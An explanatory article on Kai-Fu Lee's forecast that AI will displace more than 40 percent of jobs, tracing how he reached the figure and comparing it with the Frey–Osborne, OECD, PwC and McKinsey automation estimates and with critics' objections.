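# Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI will take more than 40 percent of jobs

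## What Lee said in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that his best-known forecast about work, made in 2019, had been too low. He had predicted that AI could displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. "I think, right now, 40% would be a very conservative estimate," he said in a pre-recorded video interview shown at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm Tech International conference in Macau, according to *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026). He said it "would be a larger number than that" because "the speed of large language ..." "Right now" describes his present opinion, not the share of jobs already lost.

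The phrase "far more than 40%" in the article's title is *Fortune*'s. Lee said only that the number would be larger, which could mean 45 percent or 80 percent. His quoted sentences also contain no verb for what happens to the jobs, and *Fortune*'s coverage uses several: "displace" in Ganglani's text, "take" in the headline above it, and "replaced" in Reisinger's (2019) report of the original forecast, *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*. A few days after the conference, Wilkins (2026) wrote up the same quotations for the website Futurism in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*. The "over 40 percent" in that title is closer to what Lee said.

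Ganglani's article gives no new percentage or date. The 15 years of the original forecast end in early 2034, so Lee may mean that machines will displace more than 40 percent of jobs by then, or that they will reach 40 percent sooner and continue past it. A reason based on speed fits both readings. The article also doesn't define a lost job, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. There seems to be no publicly available recording or transcript that would fill these gaps.

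Lee named two technologies, large language models and agents. A large language model is an AI system that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human help. A chatbot would draft a letter to a customer, while an agent could look up the account, work out the refund, send the letter and record the payment.

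Lee said in the interview that the work most at risk is "pretty much left brain things", which Ganglani explains as analytical work, brainstorming and strategy, along with "a lot of execution." Lee is using the popular idea that the left half of the brain reasons and the right half imagines as shorthand for kinds of work. He had explained the distinction more fully in August, when he launched a book at Peking University. He said there that AI outperforms people in "left brain" functions but has no "right brain", by which he meant intuitive and creative thinking. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) lists the iPhone, reusable rockets and ChatGPT itself as his examples of breakthroughs that AI could not have produced. He advised people to move towards fields with little data and towards open-ended work such as plumbing, which takes place in more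 varied and unpredictable settings than an assembly line. His most important advice was to choose work that depends on trust between people, such as nursing or teaching.

Lee's division between left-brain and right-brain work is not sharp. In December he listed brainstorming as left-brain work, though most people would call it creative. Some of the work he considers safe is also safe only for a while. He told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that open-ended manual work will be harder for AI to replace over the next 5 to 10 years, because robots lag behind; 东方财富网's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026) reprints the interview. That period ends between 2031 and 2036, a range that includes his original deadline of 2034. In another interview, excerpted on the page *Kai-Fu Lee* of the transcript archive CEOInterviews.AI, he said that AI would start with cognitive work such as call centres and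 accounting, and that blue-collar workers would then "have a similar problem". Whether his larger number includes plumbers therefore depends on progress in robotics, but the reason he gave in December concerned only language models and agents.

### Lee's career and commercial interests

Lee became known in the 1980s for his research on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. He then held senior posts at Apple, the computer maker SGI and Microsoft before becoming president of Google China, according to *Kai-Fu Lee*, a profile by his publisher, Penguin. He founded the Microsoft laboratory in Beijing that became Microsoft Research Asia. In 2009 he founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm, and in 2023 he founded 01.AI, which builds language models and sells AI systems to companies and governments.

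Sinovation and 01.AI both gain when executives believe that AI can do a great deal of human work. Sinovation manages $3 billion and invests in AI and agents, according to *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, an account of a talk in which Lee predicted that agents would become the fundamental unit of work that year. Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026) says 01.AI is "aggressively" targeting the executive suite, and quotes Lee's warning that companies that fail to adapt risk becoming obsolete within three years. *Why Kai-Fu Lee thinks companies need an AI boss* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), an interview from September, describes the choice facing chief executives as "Darwinian".

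01.AI advertises its products on the web page for Lee's 2026 management book, *AI Native*. One is "Boss AI", which includes strategic simulation and which the company promises will bring a chief executive closer to what is really going on in the firm. The page also describes a "Future Farm", a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand, where automation is to rise from 20 to 40 percent. At the conference in Macau, Lee spoke to likely customers. Macau Daily Times' *Macau positions itself as bridge for GBA innovation* (2026) describes an audience of global technology executives, and in the video Lee said a company could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300".

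Lee's forecast is open to an objection that critics have raised against AI companies in general, that warning about a product's power also advertises it. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this case about warnings of human extinction in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers who believe AI could do that will also believe it can handle routine work such as email. The argument arguably fits job forecasts even better, since many customers would like to buy work that needs no salary, whereas none want extinction. Wilkins extends the criticism to job losses. He reports it as a complaint about American executives who talk up American models, and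 introduces Lee as a non-American voice. That does little to clear Lee of the objection, because he also sells AI.

Serazio grants that the risks can be real even when warning about them is good for business. A speaker's financial stake in a claim is a good reason to check it against independent evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

Lee can also point to a long record of such warnings. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", according to a *Fortune* passage reposted in Lifeboat's *Top China VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace*. *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Ma, 2024) reports that in 2024 he still called a forecast of 50 percent by 2027 "uncannily accurate". He cannot have invented the warning to sell 01.AI's products, because the company did not exist in 2017. But he had by then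 been a venture capitalist for eight years, and in the same sentence to CNBC he promised that AI would create huge wealth and "wipe out poverty", so the record does not show that he had nothing to gain.

Lee's statements to customers are better evidence of whether he uses job losses to sell AI. Penguin's page for his book *AI Native* lists "AI will let us shrink the workforce" among four "lies" that chief executives hear. At a product launch in July, covered in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *李开复：当 AI 编程超过人类，最不需要担心的是程序员被替代* (2026), he said that AI now codes better than people, and that the threat to programmers was the least important part of this because AI can take on work without limit. Someone using job losses to attract customers would be unlikely to say these things. He also wants governments to tax the wealth that AI creates, which would presumably cost him money. Still, his message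 to employers is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If firms should not expect to shrink their workforces, it is unclear how AI would take more than 40 percent of jobs, unless the firms that adopt it drive the others out of business. His warning to Caixin about obsolete companies suggests that explanation.

Other people in the automation business draw the opposite conclusion. Herrera (2026) reported in *Tech leaders argue AI’s real future Is task augmentation, not mass layoffs* that the chief executives of the robot maker Agility Robotics and the logistics company C.H. Robinson told a *Fortune* conference in June that today's automation does not replace the whole human. That message is also commercially useful, because it reassures buyers and their staff. People with a stake in AI evidently make both predictions, so Lee's stake is little evidence of whether he is right.

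### What counts as a lost job

The executives in Herrera's article distinguished tasks from jobs, and a forecast like Lee's is hard to interpret without that distinction and a few others. In an invented example, an insurer's claims office has ten people: four clerks who enter forms, five handlers who decide claims, and a manager. AI can do all of the clerks' work, 40 percent of each handler's work, and none of the manager's.

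| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One piece of work | Entering one claim form in the database |
| Job | One person's bundle of tasks | One clerk's typing, filing and sending of receipts |
| Occupation | A class of similar jobs | Data-entry clerk: four jobs here, many more elsewhere |
| Exposure | The share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up | 100 percent for each clerk, 40 percent for each handler |
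| Displaceable | Said of a job whose work machines could technically do, whether or not anyone has lost it | The four clerks' jobs |
| Displaced | Said of a worker or job that an employer removes because a machine does the work | Three clerks, whom the insurer dismisses after buying the software |
| Gross job loss | The number of jobs removed over a period | Three |
| Net job loss | Jobs removed minus jobs created over the same period | One, because the insurer also hires two people to check the software's output |

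In the same year, it could be true that AI threatens 40 percent of this office's jobs, that AI has removed 30 percent of them, and that employment there has fallen by 10 percent. The first figure counts jobs that AI could displace, the second gross job losses, and the third net losses. It is unclear from Ganglani's article which of these Lee's larger number measures, although the McKinsey projection that Ganglani cites alongside it counts both new and displaced jobs.

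The fourth clerk still has a job because some customers send handwritten forms and the insurer does not yet trust the software with them. A job can stay displaceable for years this way without being cut. The two new employees who check the software may not be any of the three clerks who left. The net figure doesn't show this, though it matters a good deal to the people concerned.

Exposure is the easiest of these terms to misread. No handler's job is displaceable, since AI can do only 40 percent of it, but the insurer could still need fewer handlers. Five handlers who each work 40 hours a week supply 200 hours of work. If AI completely takes over 40 percent of their tasks, and every task takes equally long, 120 hours of human work remain, enough for three full-time handlers. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer could dismiss the other two. If faster handling lets the insurer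 win two-thirds more claims business, the human work rises back to 200 hours and all five handlers have a full week.

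## 2013 to 2018: estimates of how many jobs machines could do

By the time Lee made his forecast in 2019, economists had spent more than five years estimating how many jobs machines could displace. The best-known estimates for the United States ranged from 9 to 47 percent. Those two figures were based on the same expert judgements about what machines could do. They differed because one study classed whole occupations while the other classed individual workers, and because the studies used different statistical methods.

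### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated how many American jobs computer-controlled equipment could take over. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the skills, abilities and tasks they involve. Matching it to official employment figures for 2010 gave them 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs.

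They then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, choosing only the ones the group felt most sure about. An occupation got a 1 if the group judged that engineers with enough data could specify all of its tasks well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them, and a 0 if not.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine characteristics from the database to capture what makes work hard to automate. These fall under three "engineering bottlenecks". Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. The database rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing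 in a light bulb is low, packing oranges as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

The next step was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gave each occupation a score, f, based on the nine ratings, and turned the score into a probability that the occupation was automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. The scores came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar occupations have similar scores but doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between an occupation's traits and its score. For example, originality might matter only above a certain level, or only in jobs that need little dexterity. An occupation very unlike the 70 labelled ones gets a probability near 50 percent.

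Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times with different splits. Given one occupation that the experts had labelled automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The experts' labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show whether the experts were right about machines. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can judge this until a machine takes over the occupation.

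Finally, Frey and Osborne put every occupation with a probability above 70 percent in a high-risk group and every one below 30 percent in a low-risk group. The high-risk occupations employed 47 percent of American workers, the low-risk ones 33 percent, and those in between 19 percent. The 47 percent therefore includes all the workers in an occupation at 71 percent but none of those in an occupation at 69 percent. Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over the high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but they wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take.

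Most workers in transport, logistics, office support and factory production fell into the high-risk group, as did cashiers and telemarketers. Most jobs in management, education, healthcare, engineering, science and the arts were at low risk. The classifier put paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk, although both work in law.

Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, the Bank of England and the World Bank have all used the method, according to INET Oxford's staff profile of Carl Benedikt Frey. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) reports that other researchers applied the American scores to European employment figures and estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland and 59 percent in Germany were at risk of automation.

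### Occupations or individual workers

Those transfers assume that a Finnish bookkeeper does the same work as an American one. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn questioned whether even two American bookkeepers do the same work. For their study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, they used a survey in which workers in 21 countries describe their tasks.

Arntz and colleagues first gave each American respondent the Frey and Osborne probability for his or her occupation. The survey records occupations only in broad groups, so each person matched several probabilities, and an algorithm gave more weight to the matches that best fitted the person's tasks. They then estimated how the probability varied with people's tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and the size of their firm, and used the resulting equation to calculate each worker's probability. Only 9 percent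 of American workers had a probability of at least 70 percent. The average share across the 21 countries was also 9 percent, and the shares ranged from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

Bookkeeping clerks show why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98 percent probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found in another American survey that only 24 percent of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent and the share working without either was 4 percent. Most people in these "automatable" occupations therefore also do things that the experts thought machines could not do, though the shares don't measure how many of them machines could replace.

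An invented example shows how much the counting matters. A large firm employs 100 bookkeepers, who fall into three groups:

| Bookkeepers | Their work | Share that machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Recording invoices and payments, alone | 100 percent |
| 60 | The same, plus settling disputed bills with suppliers | 65 percent |
| 20 | The same, plus going through the accounts with managers in person | 60 percent |

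On average, machines could do 71 percent of the bookkeepers' work: (20 × 100 + 60 × 65 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 71. Suppose a researcher calls a job "at risk" when machines could do at least 70 percent of it. (The real studies applied the cut-off to a probability instead of a share of work, but the arithmetic has the same effect.) For the same machines and the same work, all 100 bookkeepers are at risk if the researcher classes the occupation by its average, but only 20 are if the researcher classes each bookkeeper separately, because the other 80 fall just short of the cut-off.

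Neither count measures how many bookkeepers the firm would need. As with the insurer's claims handlers, the firm could merge partly automated jobs. If the amount of work stayed the same, it could cut as many as 71 posts instead of 20. Merging would be harder if a bookkeeper needs to have recorded an invoice to settle a dispute about it.

McKinsey Global Institute's *A Future That Works*, published in January 2017, avoided the problem by counting activities. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the activities that people are paid to do worldwide, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations entirely. In the invented firm, machines could do 71 percent of the activities but could not fully automate the occupation. "Half of activities" is easy to misread as "half of jobs", which is a very different forecast.

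The accounting and consulting firm PwC agreed that researchers should look at individual workers, but thought the 9 percent estimate was much too low. PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) put 38 percent of American jobs at high risk by the early 2030s, compared with 35 percent in Germany, 30 percent in Britain and 21 percent in Japan. PwC's American estimate is the closest to Lee's, in both size and date, of those made in these years.

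PwC's analysts used the same survey as Arntz and colleagues and reproduced their results, then reran the model with three sets of worker characteristics, each of which predicted the Frey and Osborne probabilities better than the last. As the predictions improved, more jobs came out above 70 percent, because a weak model's predictions cluster around the average. A model with no information about the workers would give everyone the same average probability, and no job would pass the cut-off. PwC concluded that the small number of high-risk jobs was an artefact of the model.

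This is a strong criticism of the 9 percent estimate but a weaker argument for the 38 percent estimate. Both teams trained their models to predict Frey and Osborne's scores, which are the same for everyone in an occupation. A model that predicted them perfectly would give all bookkeepers the same score, regardless of how their work differed. Neither team had data on which individual workers machines had replaced, so it is hard to say where between 9 and 47 percent the right answer lay.

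The estimates also depend on the cut-off for counting a job as at risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini, in a 2018 OECD study whose summary beSpacific reprints, again used the expert judgements of 2013. They found that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70 percent chance of automation and that another 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent. A cut-off of 50 percent therefore gives a total of 46 percent, the "nearly half" in the title of The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*.

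Frey and Osborne later objected to counting tasks at all in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a 2023 reappraisal. They pointed out that nobody ever built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric street lights, which operators came to control from substations, made the climbing unnecessary. A researcher who assessed a lamplighter's tasks one by one would have concluded that machines could not do the job, but the job disappeared anyway. The objection also applies to their own labels from 2013, which depended on whether machines could do every task, although the group tried to allow for ways of simplifying the work. The dispute continues in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, whose summary suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

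### What the estimates left out

These studies estimated which jobs machines could do, but they left out cost, which also affects how many workers employers would replace. Frey and Osborne gave the example of eighteenth-century cotton production, which mechanised first in Britain because wages there were high relative to the price of machines. PwC wrote that in modern Britain, slow wage growth and migration from the EU had made it cheaper and less risky for many firms to hire people than to buy untested robots. Frey and Osborne expected wages to rise relative to the price of machines in the long run, so they thought cost would delay automation more than prevent it.

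Law and politics can also hold back automation. If a driverless car crashes, it may be unclear whether the carmaker, the sensor manufacturer, the software supplier or the passenger is liable. Organised workers can resist automation. Frey and Osborne mentioned a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records that the British government scrapped in 2011 after doctors opposed it. PwC expected industries to overcome most such barriers eventually, but warned that automation might not reach its full potential until well after the early 2030s.

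Even without these obstacles, firms adopt technology slowly. Arntz and colleagues cited a 2015 survey of German firms about "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for digitising industry. Only 18 percent of the firms were familiar with the idea, and 4 percent had started a project or were about to. When firms do adopt a technology, workers often keep their jobs by changing what they do. Arntz and colleagues cited research showing that in earlier waves of computerisation, workers adjusted mostly within their occupations, moving from routine tasks to work that complemented the machines.

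The largest omission is probably new jobs. Frey and Osborne considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, and McKinsey did not try to define the occupations that would emerge. Automation can create work by lowering a firm's costs and prices, which helps it sell more. Arntz and colleagues cited an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. PwC had earlier calculated that about 6 percent of British jobs in 2013 were of kinds that did not exist in 1990. It expected new kinds of work to make up 5 percent or more of British jobs by the 2030s, far fewer than the 30 percent at risk. It thought more jobs would come from people spending the wealth that automation creates, for instance on healthcare, and concluded that the net effect on employment could be positive or negative.

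All of this suggests that the estimates are too high as forecasts of job losses. But they also rest on what experts in 2013 could foresee about the technology, so they could be too low in that respect.

### The 2013 predictions in hindsight

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" does not end until 2033, so employment figures can give only an interim check. OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez made one in 2021, using risk estimates that build on the 2013 expert judgements. Employment grew in all 21 countries they studied between 2012 and 2019, but it grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The risk ranking was therefore informative about job growth, even though high-risk occupations as a group did not shrink. Automation may not be the only cause of the difference, since trade and changes in what people buy could produce a similar pattern.

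Some of the technology arrived more slowly than Frey and Osborne had expected. They had placed most transport workers in the first wave of automation, partly because of Google's driverless cars. In their reappraisal they wrote that companies had so far deployed autonomous vehicles mainly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, although robotaxi trials were under way in several cities. They noted that a fatal traffic accident, unlike a chatbot's mistake in an essay, can't easily be corrected.

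Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, led them to revise the order in which they expected work to be automated. In 2013 they had expected a first wave of automation and then a slowdown, during which machines would gradually take over repair and maintenance work as robots became more dexterous, with creative and social work coming last. Ten years later, they judged that AI could automate many social tasks that people do remotely, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to vanish. They still considered work relatively safe if it was complex and manual, required radically new ideas or depended on relationships built in person. Their revision also weakens the 9 percent estimate, because some of the contact with colleagues and customers that kept the figure low can take place online.

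Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, but they later said the study had put software engineers at low risk. In the reappraisal, they predicted that AI coding tools would not replace programmers. They compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which let people who did not know a city's streets compete with experienced taxi drivers. When Uber entered an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall. Writers, designers and programmers could similarly face more competition and lower pay without widespread job losses.

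That prediction rested partly on the belief that language models were close to their limits. Frey and Osborne argued in 2023 that developers were running short of training data, and that larger models would not expand the scope of automation much without new breakthroughs. Models have improved enormously since then, so this part of the reappraisal has held up poorly. Frey nevertheless said in April, in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), that the era of progress through more data and computing power was "gradually coming to an end". His example was the board game Go, in which amateurs with ordinary computers beat the best programs by steering them into positions that were not in their training. Lee raised his forecast eight months later because language models and agents had advanced faster than he had expected.

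## 2017 to 2019: how Lee reached 40 percent

Lee set out his original expectations in speeches, interviews and a book between 2017 and 2019. He first said that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years. By January 2019 he was saying that it could displace 40 percent of jobs within 15 years.

### From half of all jobs to 40 percent

Lee first gave a number in a CNBC interview in the spring of 2017. KFI AM 640's *The Machines Will Take Nearly 50% Our Jobs Over Next Ten Years* (2017) reported the interview on 1 May. Two weeks later, Lee repeated the number to engineering graduates at Columbia University. In the text of that speech, *An Engineer’s Guide to the Artificial Intelligence Galaxy* (2017), he called the forecast "an engineer's extrapolation based on known algorithms" but did not show the calculation. He expected AI to replace most factory workers, assistants and middlemen by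 2027, along with many reporters, doctors and teachers. In a newspaper column that June, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he warned of a "wide-scale decimation of jobs" but gave no percentage.

In November, Lee talked about tasks instead of jobs at an MIT conference, which Klein covered in *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear* (2017). Twelve days later he was on CNBC again, talking about jobs, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*. The following March, he extended his deadline to up to twenty years in *We Are Here To Create* (2018), an essay for the website Edge.

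Lee's book *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018. *A New AI Social Contract*, a review in Strategic Finance, quotes the sentence containing the forecast. Lee gave other versions that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* and to the podcast host Byron Reese in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*. The version he revised in 2026 is the one he gave on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News published the transcript as *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*.

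| When and where | Share | Place | Deadline | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017, CNBC | About half of jobs | Not stated | 10 years | "replace" |
| May 2017, Columbia | Half of jobs | Not stated | 10 years | "will replace" |
| 1 November 2017, MIT | Half of job tasks | Not stated | 10 to 15 years | "can do" |
| 13 November 2017, CNBC | Half of jobs | Not stated | 10 years | "taken over", in Futurism's wording |
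| March 2018, Edge | Half of jobs | Not stated | 15 or 20 years | "going to be replaced" |
| September 2018, *AI Superpowers* | 40 to 50 percent of jobs | United States | 15 years | "technically be able to replace" |
| 2018, IEEE Spectrum | About half of jobs | World | 15, 20 or 30 years | "in danger" |
| 2018, Voices in AI | 20 to 45 percent of jobs | Not stated | 15 years | "may be displaced" |
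| January 2019, *60 Minutes* | About 40 percent of jobs | World | 15 years | "displaceable" |

The 40 percent forecast, which Lee now calls very conservative, was a retreat from his earlier one. In 2017 he predicted that AI would replace half of all jobs by 2027, and in 2019 that it would be capable of displacing 40 percent by early 2034. Raising the figure somewhat above 40 percent would bring it roughly back to the 2017 level, but with a deadline about seven years later. According to Ma, Lee told a *Fortune* event in 2024 that people had found him too aggressive in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and said, "I was a little nervous at the time".

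The forecast shifted from the United States to the world with little explanation. The book's range of 40 to 50 percent was for American jobs, but the South China Morning Post's *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee* gave the same range for jobs globally, and Lee used a world figure on television. Small farmers and street traders make up a much larger share of workers worldwide than in the United States, so there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match.

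### "I would say displaceable"

On *60 Minutes* Lee told the correspondent Scott Pelley that AI would automate driving, shops and restaurants. Together, he said, these changes were "going to displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world" in 15 years. Pelley asked whether 40 percent of the world's jobs "will be displaced by technology". Lee answered, "I would say displaceable."

Lee was correcting himself as much as Pelley, who had only repeated Lee's verb. The correction changed the forecast from one about lost jobs to one about what machines will be able to do. But Lee did not keep to it in his next answer, when he said that steam engines and sewing machines had displaced jobs too, and that "this 40 percent, whether it is 15 or 25 years," was coming faster. That comparison makes sense only if people actually lose those jobs. His answer also extended the deadline by up to ten years.

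The book had made the same distinction. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor guessed before publication that reviewers would focus on the 40 to 50 percent, and stressed that Lee was writing about "technical ability". The qualifier was easily lost, and Reisinger's article on the *60 Minutes* interview opened without it, reporting the belief that 40 percent of jobs "will be replaced by robots". Lee is partly to blame, since most of his earlier versions of the forecast left it out.

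Taken literally, the 2019 forecast could come true in 2034 with almost everyone still at work, so employment figures alone could not refute it. Those figures are relevant to a different forecast in the book, about unemployment, which attracted much less attention.

### The sum behind the number

Lee relied on existing estimates rather than building his own model of the labour market. He told Reese that his figure of 50 percent came "at the roots" from Frey and Osborne's Oxford study, and that McKinsey's estimate for tasks was also about 50 percent. The Oxford figure covers jobs in high-risk occupations, while McKinsey's covers activities. Lee treated both as support for the same number, which probably explains why he switched so freely between jobs and tasks. In a February 2018 column quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending AI Won't Destroy Jobs*, for example, he again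 wrote about "half of our job tasks".

In a late 2018 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee explained how he chose among the published estimates. They ran from 9 to about 46 percent, he said, and he tended to go with the higher ones because the think tanks had overlooked two things. One was that the United States and China were both driving AI forward, whereas earlier technologies had depended on American companies. That is a reason to expect machines to take jobs sooner, and so to take a larger share of them by a given date.

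Lee also distinguished one-to-one replacement from industry-level disruption. In one-to-one replacement, a machine takes over one worker's role, as when a robot replaces a cashier. In industry-level disruption, a new kind of business serves the same need with far fewer people, and the old businesses shrink. Lee thought most studies had counted only one-to-one replacement.

Lee's main example was a Chinese lending app that his firm had funded. The customer types in a few details and lets the app collect data from the phone, and the app decides in about two seconds whether to lend. It uses signals that no loan officer would think of, such as the phone's battery level, which correlates slightly with repayment. Lee said the default rate was much lower than at banks. Loan officers can lose their jobs to such an app even if their own banks don't automate, because customers can switch to it.

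He made the same argument about restaurants. His firm was also funding automated fast-food outlets, and he told Voices in AI that these would probably sell food for a third to a half of the usual price. McDonald's would then need fewer workers even if it never automated any jobs itself. In WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018) he said whole industries "could be gone once people's habits have changed".

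The book adds together estimates for the two kinds of job loss. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *AI Superpowers*, at least a third of American and Chinese workers face one-to-one replacement, and at least 10 percent of jobs face "ground-up disruption", the book's term for the industry-level kind. The total is about 43 percent, within Lee's range of 40 to 50. Replacing the one-third estimate with PwC's 38 percent for the United States raises the total to 48 percent.

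Adding the parts is correct only if no job belongs to both. Suppose instead that the two kinds of automation strike independently, so that a third of the disrupted jobs are ones that machines could have taken over anyway. The total is then

1 − (2/3 × 9/10) = 0.40

or 40 percent. If every disrupted job is also open to one-to-one replacement, the total stays at a third. Lee may have meant the 10 percent to cover only additional jobs, but his examples do overlap. In his Edge essay he wrote that software would replace loan officers outright, because lending is a simple problem with one measurable goal. Loan officers therefore belong in the first part of the sum as well as the second.

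The 10 percent is also the part with the least evidence behind it. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee wrote that Lee defends the book's main propositions "primarily with anecdotes", though he admired the book and respected Lee's experience. The anecdotes were often about companies Lee had invested in. Lee told Reese that his firm was looking at technology to displace seven categories of worker, including cashiers, fruit pickers, telemarketers and customer service staff, which together held about 150 million jobs worldwide. That was less than 5 percent of the world's roughly 3.3 billion workers at the time, while 40 percent would be about 1.3 billion. Lee was describing only one investor's portfolio, but most of the 40 percent has to come from jobs outside those seven categories.

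Lee had another reason to think the Oxford figure was too low. He told Reese that Frey and Osborne wrote before deep learning had "come out" and would not have expected machines to challenge radiologists. Deep learning, the method behind most of the AI of those years, uses networks with many layers of simple calculating units to learn patterns from huge numbers of examples. Lee's dates are a little off. His own book, *AI Superpowers*, places the turning point in 2012, when a deep learning system won a well-known image recognition contest, according to a Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2020). Frey and Osborne published a year later and consulted machine learning researchers. Still, few people in 2013 knew how far the method would go.

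### Why he expected fewer people to lose their jobs

Lee told Reese that the book was about "technical capability as opposed to actual employment" and that he was "not predicting a 50% unemployment". He said that whether an employer replaces someone also depends on labour unions, pensions, regulation and loyalty between employer and staff, and that AI would create some jobs.

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee predicted unemployment of around 20 to 25 percent in the United States, according to Robert Atkinson's review of the same title. The upper figure is about the country's rate in the worst year of the Great Depression. The range is exactly half of the 40 to 50 percent of jobs that Lee thought machines could displace, which suggests that he halved that figure as a rule of thumb rather than estimating unemployment separately.

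Lee also expected AI to hurt people who kept their jobs. According to AI and Faith's review of *AI Superpowers*, more unemployed people would compete for fewer jobs, which would weaken everyone's bargaining power over pay. The book cites a study by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI would affect 80 percent of workers when lower wages are counted along with lost jobs.

Lee was more hopeful with Reese. He said that if 25 or 30 percent of workers lost their jobs, care work, nursing and teaching could absorb them, provided they were trained and the new jobs offered fair wages and some status. The book's unemployment figure is therefore best read as a warning about what would happen without such measures.

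Lee thought teaching could survive heavy automation. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that AI could take over about 60 percent of a teacher's work, such as marking, drills and pronunciation practice, and that teachers would use the time to mentor their students. But he told Reese that AI could do perhaps 10 percent of a paralegal's work in 2018 and might do 50 percent in ten years, so law firms would need fewer paralegals. The two forecasts differ because Lee assumed that schools would pay for more human attention per pupil and that law firms would not want much more paralegal work. Those assumptions about demand are plausible, but they don't follow from what AI can do.

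### Atkinson's objections

Atkinson, an economist who headed the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praised the half of the book about China but rejected the half about jobs. He wrote that "most legitimate studies" predicted that AI would replace 10 to 25 percent of jobs and that unemployment would stay below 8 percent.

This objection is weak on the share of jobs. Atkinson's review names no studies, and PwC's 38 percent and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent both fall outside his range. He also wrote that Lee assumed AI "will replace" the jobs, although the book says only that it will technically be able to. His objection is stronger on unemployment, where Lee was predicting an economic outcome and had much less research to support him.

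Atkinson's main criticism was that Lee had committed the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people to do. But companies automate to save money, and the savings lower prices or raise wages. People spend the extra money, and other businesses hire workers to meet the new demand. Atkinson said that productivity had risen in this way for 200 years without reducing the number of jobs.

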